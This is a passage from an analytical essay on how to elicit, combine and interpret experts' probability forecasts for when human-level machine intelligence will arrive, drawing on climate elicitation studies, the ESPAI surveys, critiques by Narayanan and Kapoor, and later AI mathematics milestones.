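Older Americans were able to report probabilities as ranges in a large survey. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, added questions to the 2016 round of the Health and Retirement Study. They first asked respondents without dementia for their percentage chance of developing it. They then asked whether the answer was exact, or rounded or approximate. Respondents who said it was rounded or approximate could then give either an exact figure or a range.

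Nearly half of the respondents held imprecise probabilities that they would develop dementia, and almost a third of the rest had rounded their first answer. An ordinary survey would have recorded every first answer as exact. The researchers show that ignoring rounding and imprecision can lead to wrong predictions about who will buy long-term care insurance.

Giustinelli and colleagues also found that people's first answers tended to overstate small probabilities and understate large ones, compared with what they said after the follow-up questions. Demanding a single number can therefore distort the answer as well as hide how vague the belief is. The same respondents were often vague about whether they would need long-term care or buy insurance for it, but much less so when they could suppose they knew whether they would have dementia. AI researchers might similarly give narrower ranges for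 HLMI if a surveyor told them what to assume about regulation, wars and investment.

Some vagueness may come from the definition of the event. Wallsten and Budescu point out that people can have a precise probability that the temperature at noon will be above 75°F, but not that noon will be "warm". HLMI and FAOL are defined more precisely than "warm" but less precisely than a temperature threshold.

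Climate scientists have given probability ranges for events that, like HLMI, have no close precedent. *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (Kriegler, Hall and colleagues, 2009) reports a survey of 52 experts, who filled in an interactive computer questionnaire between October 2005 and April 2006. It covers five possible changes: reorganization of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation, melting of the Greenland ice sheet, disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon rainforest and a shift to more persistent El Niño conditions. Nine experts declined to give any probabilities. The other 43 chose which changes to assess and, for low, medium and high warming up to 2200, gave a lower and an upper probability that the world would trigger each change, meaning that it would begin or become inevitable.

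A third of the ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0% to 100%, and some experts expressed near ignorance. Among people who rated themselves most expert, 38% of the ranges were that wide. The answers were still informative. With one exception, every expert's bounds rose with warming. Under high warming, most experts' lower bounds were at least 10% for all five changes, and at least 50% for Greenland and the Amazon.

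Kriegler and colleagues used these ranges to derive conservative lower bounds for the chance of triggering at least one of the five changes. The bound was 16% for warming of 2–4°C above the level in 2000, and 56% for warming above 4°C. So even on a cautious reading of very vague answers, at least one change was more likely than not under high warming. A policymaker can use that conclusion without knowing the exact probability.

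Asking about a specific disaster can make it seem more likely, but an expert could express concern by giving an upper probability above zero and doubt by giving a lower probability of zero. The researchers acknowledge that taking part was voluntary, which may have attracted people who were more worried than average.

But ranges may depend on the wording of the question just as single numbers do. A critic might add that a range replaces one falsely exact number with two. The false exactness is less serious when the bounds are Walley's prices, because setting the lower bound a little too low only makes Dana turn down a few good bets.

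### Combining several people's ranges

Suppose Dana's range for HLMI within 20 years is 10% to 40%, Omar's is 30% to 50%, and a third expert, Mei, gives 35% to 75%. An analyst could take their intersection, which contains only the probabilities that all three allow. She could average the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately. Or she could take the union, which keeps every probability that at least one of them allows.

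| Pooling rule | Combined range |
|---|---|
| Intersection | 35% to 40% |
| Averaged bounds, equal weights | 25% to 55% |
| Averaged bounds, each weight up to 50% above or below equal | 21% to 61% |
| Averaged bounds, each weight up to 100% above or below equal | 17% to 67% |
| Union | 10% to 75% |

The intersection is far narrower than anyone's own range, so it loses the vagueness the experts reported. Using it makes sense only if every expert is certain to be right about which probabilities to exclude. If Mei had answered 45% to 75%, the intersection would have been empty, because her range would not have overlapped with Dana's.

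Averaged bounds always exist, but they hide disagreement. If one expert says exactly 10% and another says exactly 70%, the average is exactly 40%, as if they had agreed. The union preserves the disagreement but lets one extreme person set each end. It can only grow as more people join the panel, so a survey of thousands could easily end up with a range of 0% to 100%. In Walley's terms, a group that uses the intersection will buy a ticket if any member would, while a group that uses the union will buy only if every member would.

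Kriegler and colleagues tried several rules and preferred to average the bounds from only the experts who rated themselves highest on each subject. They also let the weights vary by 50% and by 100%, as in the middle rows of the table, because they had no good way to judge the experts' quality. This is a reasonable compromise, since it allows for some doubt about whom to trust without giving one outlier complete control over the result.

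The choice of rule can change the conclusion. Basili and Crudu (2021), in *Aggregation of Experts Opinions and the Assessment of Tipping Points*, combined the same climate ranges using the Steiner point, a kind of centre for a set of probabilities, which for a single range is the midpoint. They concluded that tipping events may have relatively large probabilities, contrary to the usual view that they are unlikely catastrophes. But the midpoint of a range from 0% to 100% is 50%, so this rule can make an expert who claims to know almost nothing appear to think the event is fairly likely.

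### A range for HLMI within 20 years

In ESPAI, the typical answers give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years in the fixed-probability format and a 30% chance in the fixed-year format. An analyst can treat each number as a range of zero width. The intersection of the two ranges is then empty, and averaging them gives 40%, the same as the first view's answer. Only the union keeps both numbers, and filling the gap between them gives a range of 30% to 50%.

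The answers about occupations make the range much wider. The typical fixed-year answer gives FAOL a 2% chance within 20 years. If HLMI implies FAOL, someone who gives that answer can't consistently give HLMI more than 2%, so the range for HLMI becomes 2% to 50%. The bottom could be as low as zero, because 2% is only a ceiling. If respondents were thinking of adoption when they answered about FAOL, HLMI doesn't imply FAOL in the sense they had in mind, and the analyst should go back to 30% to 50%.

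The analyst constructs either range. No ESPAI respondent stated one, because the survey asked for single numbers, and every respondent may have had an exact probability in mind. The range also leaves out most of the disagreement between respondents, since it uses only typical answers. In Adamczewski's figures for 2023, even the middle 70% of individual answers ran from 4% to 75%. An analyst who reports 2% to 50% as "what experts believe" therefore makes much the same mistake as one who reports 40%.

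ESPAI could test whether vagueness explains the gap between the two formats by adding the follow-up questions from the dementia survey. If people given the fixed-year format mostly answered 20% to 55%, and people given the other format mostly implied 25% to 60%, then both groups would have similar vague beliefs but give different numbers depending on the format. If the ranges were instead 25% to 35% and 45% to 55%, vagueness could not explain the gap, and the format would have changed what people were willing to say.

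Published ranges sometimes look like imprecise credences but may instead reflect disagreement among forecasters. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a "35-65% chance" that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. All six authors may share that range, or each may have an exact number and the range may cover the spread between them. The wording fits both readings, but a spread is more likely, because the six keep separate forecasts and the same post describes Daniel Kokotajlo as the most bullish of them and cites his individual probabilities.

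The difference would show if someone offered each of the six, for $50, a ticket that pays $100 if that event happens. If they all shared an imprecise credence of 35% to 65%, none of them would have to buy or sell. If the range instead reflects different individual credences, the author at 65% should want to buy and the one at 35% should want to sell.

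## Fourth view: do not merge the experts, or do not base policy on their numbers

Averaging answers, weighting experts and combining their ranges all produce one forecast for the whole panel. Some people who work with expert judgement think analysts should stop before that step. Some of them want analysts to present experts with different theories of how the world works side by side, each with their own numbers. Others think policymakers should ignore numbers that nobody can justify. Someone can accept one of these views and reject the other. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, generally prefers not to combine experts but still wants governments to use their probabilities. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want governments to disregard the probabilities that forecasters give for human extinction from AI.

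### Sixteen climate experts

In 1995 Morgan and David Keith published interviews with 16 climate experts. Each expert gave a probability distribution for climate sensitivity, which is how much the average global temperature would eventually rise if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Morgan and Keith plotted the distributions one above another. All but one of the experts largely agreed.

They agreed much less about the temperature difference between the poles and the equator, which is closely related. Some even disagreed about whether doubling carbon dioxide would make it larger or smaller. Climate sensitivity was already widely discussed, so the experts may have agreed on it partly because they had all read the same estimates. AI experts could similarly name the same year for HLMI for different reasons.

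Averaging the 16 distributions would give the outlier a weight of one sixteenth. Morgan, Keith and their co-authors argue against this in CCSP 5.2, a 2009 guide to scientific uncertainty for the US Climate Change Science Program. An opinion poll measures what a population thinks, but these interviews were meant to find out about the climate, and the outlier could be right and everyone else wrong. The guide's authors recommend working out what each expert's view implies for the decision, so that policymakers can see whether the disagreement matters. For this advice they cite an earlier book and Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*

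They object to averaging only in some cases. If the experts' distributions overlap a lot, the method of combining them makes little difference. They would analyse rival schools of thought separately "instead of papering them over" if the schools barely overlap. Morgan's later review, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), also treats combining as sensible in some cases and not in others.

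Equal weighting has a further problem when experts hold rival theories, because it treats the share of experts who hold a theory as the probability that it is true. Suppose 12 of 16 experts hold one theory and four hold another. A plain average in effect gives the majority's theory a 75% chance of being true. If the interviewers had invited eight more experts who held the minority's theory, that chance would have been 50%, even though nobody had learned anything new.

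ESPAI's combined date also depends on who replies. Grace reports that in 2023, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. As a group they expected HLMI sooner, so a more representative set of replies would probably have given an earlier date.

A consensus can also hide how unsure individual experts are. In 2005 Morgan and two colleagues interviewed 24 specialists on aerosols, fine particles in the air that affect how much heat the Earth absorbs. The CCSP report compared their estimates of this effect with the range that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published soon afterwards. Even on a generous reading of the panel's range, 13 of the 24 thought the value could be lower, and seven thought it could be higher. This is good evidence that a committee can settle on too narrow a range. It is weaker evidence against averaging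 probability distributions, which keeps the extreme values.

### Planning for a date that nobody expects

Suppose Dana thinks that larger versions of today's AI systems will be enough to reach HLMI, which she expects in about 5 years. Omar thinks it needs discoveries that are decades away, and expects it in about 45 years. A government wants a retraining scheme to be ready shortly before HLMI arrives. A scheme that starts too late fails to help people who lose their jobs, and one that starts too early teaches skills that are out of date by the time people need them. The table gives invented total costs in billions of dollars.

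| Retraining scheme | Cost if Dana is right | Cost if Omar is right | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready in 4 years | 20 | 90 | 55 |
| Ready in 20 years | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Ready in 40 years | 100 | 20 | 60 |

An analyst who averages the two forecasts gets 25 years and will recommend the scheme that is ready in 20. That scheme comes far too late if Dana is right, and costs three times as much as the best scheme if Omar is right. It also has the highest average cost of the three schemes.

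Averaging probabilities avoids this mistake. If the analyst gives each theory a 50% chance, she will choose the scheme that is ready in four years. But she can bring the mistake back by publishing only the median of the combined forecast. The combined curve rises to about 50% around year 5, stays almost flat for decades and rises again around year 45. The median could therefore fall almost anywhere in those decades, when neither expert expects HLMI to arrive.

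The choice of scheme is also sensitive to the weight the analyst gives Dana's theory. If that weight were below about 47%, the 40-year scheme would have a lower average cost than the four-year one. A policymaker could work this out from both experts' columns, but not from the combined forecast alone. This is a stronger reason to keep the experts separate than the risk of a bad average, which a careful analyst can avoid.

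A compromise policy can also be a sensible choice even if it is wrong according to both theories. Suppose a small scheme that can expand quickly would cost 45 whoever is right. Dana and Omar would both call it a mistake, because each expects another scheme to cost only 20. But a government that can't tell which of them is right would do better on average with the small scheme than with any of the others.

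Morgan's firmest advice is that analysts should not combine experts' distributions before feeding them into a non-linear computer model, in which the output doesn't change in proportion to the inputs. This rule seems too strict when only one input is uncertain. If the analyst averages the two experts' probabilities, the model's average cost will be halfway between its average costs under Dana's and Omar's forecasts, however non-linear the model is.

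The danger is real when the model has two or more inputs. Suppose Dana also expects employers to take 2 years to adopt HLMI, while Omar expects them to take 20. The analyst merges the arrival dates, separately merges the adoption times and has the model draw from both. A quarter of its runs combine arrival in 5 years with 20-year adoption, and another quarter combine arrival in 45 years with 2-year adoption, so half of the runs describe a future that neither expert believes in. The analyst can avoid this by running the model once for each expert and comparing the results.

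### Separating the experts on HLMI

ESPAI's 2,778 respondents are too many to make sense of side by side, so an analyst would have to group them by theory. ESPAI mostly collects dates and probabilities, which don't show why people expect HLMI when they do. Interviews would work better because they could establish, for example, who agrees with Lifland and who agrees with Erdil about whether high benchmark scores mean that advanced AI is close. The analyst could then publish one arrival curve for each school of thought.

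This would not remove the inconsistency between question formats, but interviewers could check each expert's answers for it by repeating some questions in different forms, as CCSP suggests.

The guide also notes that uncertainty about what a question means can be as large as the uncertainty from the method of eliciting a curve, or larger. The gap between HLMI and FAOL fits that pattern. According to the guide, careful pilot testing can largely solve this problem. But Grace says the ESPAI team tested its questions by having people talk through what they thought the questions meant, and the gap remained.

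One objection to showing experts' forecasts separately is that readers will pick the one they like. A minister who doesn't want to pay for retraining can cite Omar, and a company that wants emergency subsidies can cite Dana. This objection has no bearing on whether the experts' numbers deserve any weight.

Merging the experts doesn't prevent selective quotation either, because readers can still choose between ESPAI's date for HLMI and its date for FAOL. A better safeguard is to publish the consequences alongside each forecast. The table would show voters that the minister's 40-year scheme will cost 100 instead of 20 if Omar is wrong. The minister could still choose it, but would have to defend that risk.

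### When nobody can justify the number

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, start from what makes government action legitimate. They think a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it restricts the open release of AI models, for instance, it owes an explanation to everyone who would have benefited from them, and an expert's bare statement that the chance of extinction is 10% doesn't provide one. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts as academic work or as a guide for companies.

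Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. One is to show how often similar things have happened. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, a group forecasters call a reference class. There is no good reference class for human extinction from AI. People have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from either whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

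Another way to get a probability is to calculate it from a theory that both sides trust. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. AI has no comparable theory, because the outcome depends on technical progress and on how people govern the technology.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which varies greatly from one forecaster to another. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

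A forecaster who can't explain her judgement might still point to her track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction, that extinction forecasts take too long to check, and that ordinary scoring barely penalises people for exaggerating very small risks.

They support the last point with a calculation. In it, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, this floor affects one event in a hundred. On those events it worsens the Brier score by less than 0.01², so the average over all events changes by less than 0.01³, or one in a million. They estimate that we would need about a trillion questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead, because luck would affect the scores far more than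 such a small difference in skill.

This figure depends on their assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same questions, luck affects them almost equally and mostly cancels out. By the same kind of calculation, about 80,000 questions would then be enough, or about 800 if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. So it is possible to detect people who exaggerate small risks, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor say. But results from 800 questions about lightning strikes and plane crashes might still be poor evidence of who is right about AI.

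### From extinction to arrival dates

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about forecasts of extinction, and they are more favourable to forecasts of AI milestones. They accept that a good record of forecasting earlier milestones is evidence of skill at forecasting later ones. They also think forecasts need less justification when the stakes are lower, as when a government prepares for economic disruption.

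Forecasts of HLMI are harder to test than forecasts of milestones, but easier to test than forecasts of extinction. They mostly avoid the difficulty of scoring forecasts of very small risks, because most of the probabilities that matter for an arrival date are well above 1%. Suppose a series of events each have a 50% chance of happening, and one forecaster gives them 30% while another gives them 50%. After about 70 independent questions, there would be a 95% chance that the second forecaster had the better score. But it would still take a long time to learn whose HLMI forecasts were better, and skill at short-run questions may not carry over to HLMI.

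The demand for a reference class is somewhat justified here too. Nobody has seen HLMI, but people have seen AI reach many narrower milestones and can compare when it reached them with earlier forecasts. This gives them more evidence than they have for extinction, though they can't infer from it how many milestones are left.

Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the theory behind several studies that forecast when AGI will arrive. These studies assume that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, and then make further assumptions about how much a brain uses. They consider these assumptions far weaker than the physics behind asteroid forecasts. The comparison is fair, but a government that insisted on the standards of asteroid science would also have to ignore most economic forecasts.

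They also worry that people will disagree about whether a milestone has arrived. In 2024, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040 at 96%, as judged by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought that exam results gave too little information about the real world to guide policy. HLMI is closer to what governments care about, but its arrival would be harder to recognise.

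They are harshest about surveys. They consider it "misinformative" to poll researchers and publish the combined numbers, and think policymakers should ignore the result. They doubt that combining forecasts makes them more accurate, since most forecasters might share biases. They also warn that published medians can become anchors for later forecasters. This could affect ESPAI, whose 2023 invitations linked to papers on earlier rounds, so some respondents may have seen the previous dates before giving their own.

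The inconsistency between question formats strengthens their case. If a government restricted AI because experts gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, it would have to explain why it hadn't used the other format's figure of 34 years, and so far it would have no good explanation. The inconsistency would matter less to a government that only wanted to know whether HLMI might arrive during the careers of people now leaving school, since both figures fall within a working life. But critics could then point to the much later date for FAOL. The answers don't support any particular year, but it doesn't follow that governments should ignore them.

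### Guesses that policy makes anyway

Grace replies to the general complaint that experts have no sound basis for predicting the future of AI by arguing that policy already depends on guesses. A government that decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully is guessing how large the benefits and harms will be, even if it never writes a number down. Grace would prefer to use trustworthy models, but where none exist, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

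This is a good reply to the view that forecasts should carry no weight, but it doesn't affect the case for keeping experts separate, because a survey can show people's guesses without merging them. It also doesn't justify relying on the exact dates. Grace agrees that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, and calls the results rough estimates. She thinks they are often a better reason for urgent further analysis than for acting on the exact numbers. Her disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor about arrival dates is mainly over whether a survey can justify looking more closely.

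Uncertainty is also a problem for both sides of the argument, as a reader pointed out in the comments on the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a forecast without a track record. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high. Their essay puts the burden of proof on people who want to limit others' freedom, a principle that would hold no matter when HLMI arrives.

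Another commenter pointed out that a government choosing a policy needs to know what difference the policy would make, which it can't learn from a single probability of disaster. The same is true of a single arrival date. A government considering limits on the computing power used to train AI needs one forecast of when HLMI will arrive with the limits and another without them.

If officials dropped the numbers, they would have to describe the future in words, which people interpret differently. Morgan asked senior advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency what probabilities they attached to words proposed for its cancer guidelines. The lowest probability they would call "likely" differed between advisers by a factor of about 10,000, and some probabilities were "likely" to one adviser and "not likely" to another. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people misread numbers too. Lina Khan,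 then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%, which they consider about a thousand times too high for an optimist. But because she gave a number, they could see how much their idea of optimism differed from hers.

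## Which question format gives the more accurate dates?

If we knew which question format gives more accurate dates, we could choose between the 17-year and 34-year figures for HLMI instead of averaging the formats. Grace and colleagues wrote in their paper on the 2023 survey that they did not know which format was better. But there is some evidence from psychology, from experiments on quantities with known values, and from AI milestones that researchers forecast in 2016.

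### Why the formats might give different dates

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives typical answers for several occupations as well as for HLMI. Some dates that people named in the fixed-probability format were also years used in the fixed-year questions, so we can compare the two groups' probabilities for the same year.

| Event | Years ahead | Fixed-probability group | Fixed-year group |
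|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver automated | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver automated | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson automated | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon automated | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| Surgeon automated | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher automated | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| HLMI | 40 | 50% | 30% |

The two groups agreed on the probability for truck drivers in 10 years. In every other case the fixed-year group gave a lower probability, so something must have lowered its answers, raised the other group's, or both.

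Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed in 2005 that people dividing probability among several options start with equal shares, then adjust too little for what they know. The HLMI question names three years, which split the future into four periods: the next 10 years, the 10 after that, the 20 after that, and everything later, including never. Equal shares would give a 25% chance of HLMI within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 75% within 40. The typical answers were 1%, 10% and 30%, so a pull towards equal shares would have raised them and made HLMI look closer. It therefore can't explain why fixed-year questions produce later dates for HLMI, and if it affected the answers, respondents expected HLMI even later than they said. It could explain part of the gap for truck drivers and retail salespeople, where the typical answers were above equal shares and the pull would have lowered them.

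Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed in 1994 that people tend to give an event a higher probability when they consider separately the different ways it could happen, which they called unpacking. A fixed-year question unpacks arrival within 40 years into arrival within 10, within 20 and within 40, which should raise the last probability and again make HLMI look closer. Unpacking fits the gap between HLMI and FAOL much better. Each job that respondents consider before the FAOL question is a way for full automation to fail, so considering the jobs one by one should make failure seem more likely.

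Some people also say 50% when they mean that they don't know. In the fixed-year format, this would raise the low probabilities that people usually give HLMI, so it would also make the dates earlier, not later. A similar confusion could arise in the fixed-probability format, where the question supplies the 50%. ESPAI describes 50% as "an even chance". Dana might answer with the first year for which she feels unable to say either way, which could be well before the year when she would bet on HLMI at even odds. That would make the fixed-probability dates too early.

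Anchoring, which means starting from a number already in view and moving too little from it, could work in two ways. Respondents may take the years in a fixed-year question as a hint about the reasonable range. Someone who expects HLMI in a century would then shift towards 40 years, which is again the wrong direction to explain the gap. But people may also anchor on their own previous answer, and ESPAI lists the lowest probability and the nearest year first. If Dana names a year 15 years away for a 10% chance and then moves too little, her date for 50% will be too early. If Omar gives 1% for 10 years ahead and moves too little, his probability for 40 years ahead will be too low. This would explain the gap. It would also be a good reason to average the formats, since one would give dates earlier than people believe and the other would give later ones. A surveyor could test this explanation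 by reversing the order for half of the respondents.

The remaining explanation is that people asked "how many years until" assume the event will happen. Suppose Dana thinks there is a 60% chance that HLMI will ever arrive, but forgets the other 40% when she names a year. If she says there is a 50% chance within 40 years, her overall probability of arrival by then is 0.6 × 50% = 30%, which is the typical fixed-year answer.

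This explanation is less convincing for the occupations. To turn 50% into 10% for AI researchers, respondents would have to see an 80% chance that their own job would never be automated. For retail salespeople, the fixed-year group gave a 91.5% chance of automation within 50 years, so it saw little chance of "never". Multiplying the fixed-probability group's 90% for 20 years ahead by 91.5% gives about 82%, still far above the fixed-year group's 60%. Some respondents also wrote "never" in the fixed-probability format, so not everyone took arrival for granted. These figures are typical answers from different people, but they suggest that neglecting "never" explains only part of the gap.

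Most of the biases that affect only fixed-year answers would make HLMI look too close, and so would the most plausible bias in fixed-probability answers. This is a modest reason to think that the fixed-year dates are nearer to what researchers believe, but they may not be nearer to the truth. If researchers underestimate AI, a question that makes them give earlier dates than they believe could produce the better forecast by accident.

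### Experiments on quantities with known values

Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, used a probability wheel, a disc with a coloured sector whose size shows a probability. In one method, the wheel stayed fixed and people looked for the value of the quantity that matched it, as in a fixed-probability question. In the other, the value stayed fixed and people judged its probability, as in a fixed-year question. Fixing the value gave slightly but consistently better results on monotonicity (whether a person's curve keeps rising, as coherence requires) and on the accuracy and precision of the quantiles. It was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it.

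*Assessment of probability distributions for continuous random variables* (Hora, Hora and Dodd, 1992) studied scientists and engineers, who were more like ESPAI's respondents. They were taking part in a formal study of the risks from nuclear power stations, and estimated quantities from an almanac as part of their training in giving probabilities. One method was bisection, a form of fixed-probability question in which a person names the value that the true answer is equally likely to be above or below, then splits each half in the same way. The other method asked for probabilities at fixed values. The results differed little, though calibration was slightly better with bisection.

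Earlier studies had found strong results in the opposite direction. Hora and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in how each study obtained the end points of people's distributions. This matters because someone has to choose the values in a fixed-value question. If an experimenter who knows that a river is 800 miles long asks about 500, 1,000 and 1,500 miles, respondents can infer its approximate length from her choice. The fixed-value format could then produce more accurate answers without helping people express their beliefs.

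Grace and colleagues say that the two formats give different answers, and cite as evidence a 2016 study by Thomas Wallsten and colleagues on efficient ways to elicit distributions for quantities. Even with that study, Grace's team was unsure which format to prefer.

Some of these findings should carry over to dates. If people find it easier to judge a probability than to search for a quantile, that should be as true of years as of river lengths. The fixed-year format might have an even larger advantage for dates, because HLMI may never arrive and only that format lets people express this easily.

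However, any advantage that came from well-chosen values would disappear, because a surveyor who asks about 10, 20 and 40 years doesn't know when HLMI will arrive. Her choice of years can only reflect what she thinks is worth asking about. In 2016, AI Impacts typed 40 by mistake when it meant to ask about 50 years, and it kept 40 in later rounds so that the results would remain comparable.

The typing error may have done no harm, because Hora and colleagues also found evidence that logarithmic scales can improve calibration. On such a scale, equal steps multiply a quantity by the same amount, so 10, 20 and 40 years are evenly spaced. This suits an event that some people expect in five years and others in two centuries.

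The conditions were also very different from ESPAI's. The nuclear specialists had training, while ESPAI respondents fill in an online form in a few minutes. Errors about unrelated almanac facts tend to go in both directions, but one unexpected advance in AI can make a whole set of dates too late. These experiments slightly favour fixed-year questions, but not enough to justify dropping the 17-year figure and keeping the 34-year one.

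### Percentages and odds

The scale on which people answer can matter far more than whether they give years or probabilities. In a 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Bouchard gives the results in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is smaller by a factor of 750,000.

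The respondents were college graduates, according to Grace and colleagues. The two versions differed in both the scale and the examples, so this comparison can't show which mattered more. Grace and colleagues emphasise the examples. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving some people odds without examples and others percentages with examples.

A co-author of the LEAP report replied to Bouchard that this was a problem with measuring very small probabilities and should be kept separate from the effects of wording in general. That is fair for the middle of an arrival curve. If Dana gives HLMI a 30% chance within 40 years, a change of scale could at most roughly triple her answer, and a fall to one in a million would be very surprising. But the early end of the curve is more vulnerable. In 2016 the typical fixed-year answer was 0.01% for FAOL within 20 years and 0% for the automation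 of AI researchers within 10 years. Whether someone writes 1%, 0.01% or 0% for an event she considers very unlikely may depend heavily on the scale she is shown. Governments that want to prepare for a surprisingly early HLMI need these early probabilities.

Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' quantitative training might reduce the effect. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risks seemed to give higher estimates, which suggests to them that further examples wouldn't lower the estimates radically. The second argument is weak because people who worry about AI are more likely to think about it, and because thinking about AI is different from comparing its risks with those of lightning.

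Nobody knows the true chance of extinction, so the experiment can't show which scale is more accurate. It shows only that at least one of the medians must be far off. To find out which scale is more accurate, experimenters would need to test both on rare events with known frequencies.

### How the 2016 forecasts had done by 2023

ESPAI respondents also forecast narrower milestones, some of which have arrived. Levermore (2023), then at Rethink Priorities, scored the forecasts for the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey. The survey asked when each would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. Six and a half years had passed since the survey, but Levermore scored the forecasts at five and a half years to allow a year for the work.

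By that standard, 10 milestones had arrived, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. The experts' typical answers implied about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. When Levermore shuffled the dates among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, so the experts seem to have known something about which would come first. AI had advanced faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

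These scores cover only the fixed-probability answers, because the fixed-year questions asked about 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and none of those dates had arrived yet. But Levermore also calculated how experts would have scored if their dates had been earlier or later.

| Dates compared with the experts' answers | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| Unchanged | 0.21 |
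| 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 |

In 2016, fixed-year questions made the expected wait for HLMI about 1.4 times as long. If they did the same for narrower milestones, the table suggests that the fixed-year group would have done worse by 2023. This is weak evidence, partly because of how Levermore scored the forecasts. He rounded each one to the last probability whose date had passed, and to 10% if none had. Only eight milestones had passed their 50% date, so making all the dates later could worsen the score only through those eight. The differences are also small compared with the effect of a few judgements about what AI had achieved. Changing the verdict on two milestones moved the experts' score from 0.19 to 0.21.

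It's also unclear how much the formats differed for these milestones. AI Impacts says people "consistently" gave later dates in the fixed-year format, including for most of the narrower tasks. Levermore checked ten tasks for which both formats gave a probability for 10 years ahead, and disagrees with "consistently". The fixed-year answers implied later dates for five tasks, the same dates for three and earlier dates for two. For a song good enough for the US Top 40, one group typically gave 50% and the other 27.5%. The fixed-year group expected an earlier date for a new song that listeners couldn't tell from one by Taylor Swift.

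The two accounts are compatible. Leaving out ties, five of seven tasks went the way AI Impacts describes. A real tendency might look like that in a small sample, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, 45% of the time. Where Grace and colleagues give a legible count, between 24 and 52 people answered about each milestone, with about half in each format, so the typical answer for any one task in one format could easily be off by several years.

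### The Riemann hypothesis

Some of the milestones that researchers placed furthest away have since arrived, or come close. In 2016 the combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for young mathematicians, within 34 years. The same forecast was 43 years for AI that routinely and autonomously chooses and proves theorems worthy of top journals. By 2023 that forecast had fallen to 22 years. Respondents that year also forecast 27 years, or about 2050, for AI to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million.

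The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is one of the seven (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he discovered it while working with Anthropic's model Claude. He had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them, but "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

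The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a proof-checking language. A day later, volunteers from the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used two independent tools to confirm that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and checked the reasoning with several separately written programs.

AI may have reached the 2023 milestone even earlier. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier-Stokes problem on fluid motion, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Either way, the milestone took about three years instead of the forecast 27.

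The milestone about publishable theorems is harder to judge. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October that human experts had worked through another AI proof, this one of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Results like these are clearly good enough for top journals. But mathematicians had posed these problems long before, so the proofs don't show that AI can choose its own theorems. Alpöge's proof was also not autonomous. The Putnam looks much easier, since its problems have known solutions.

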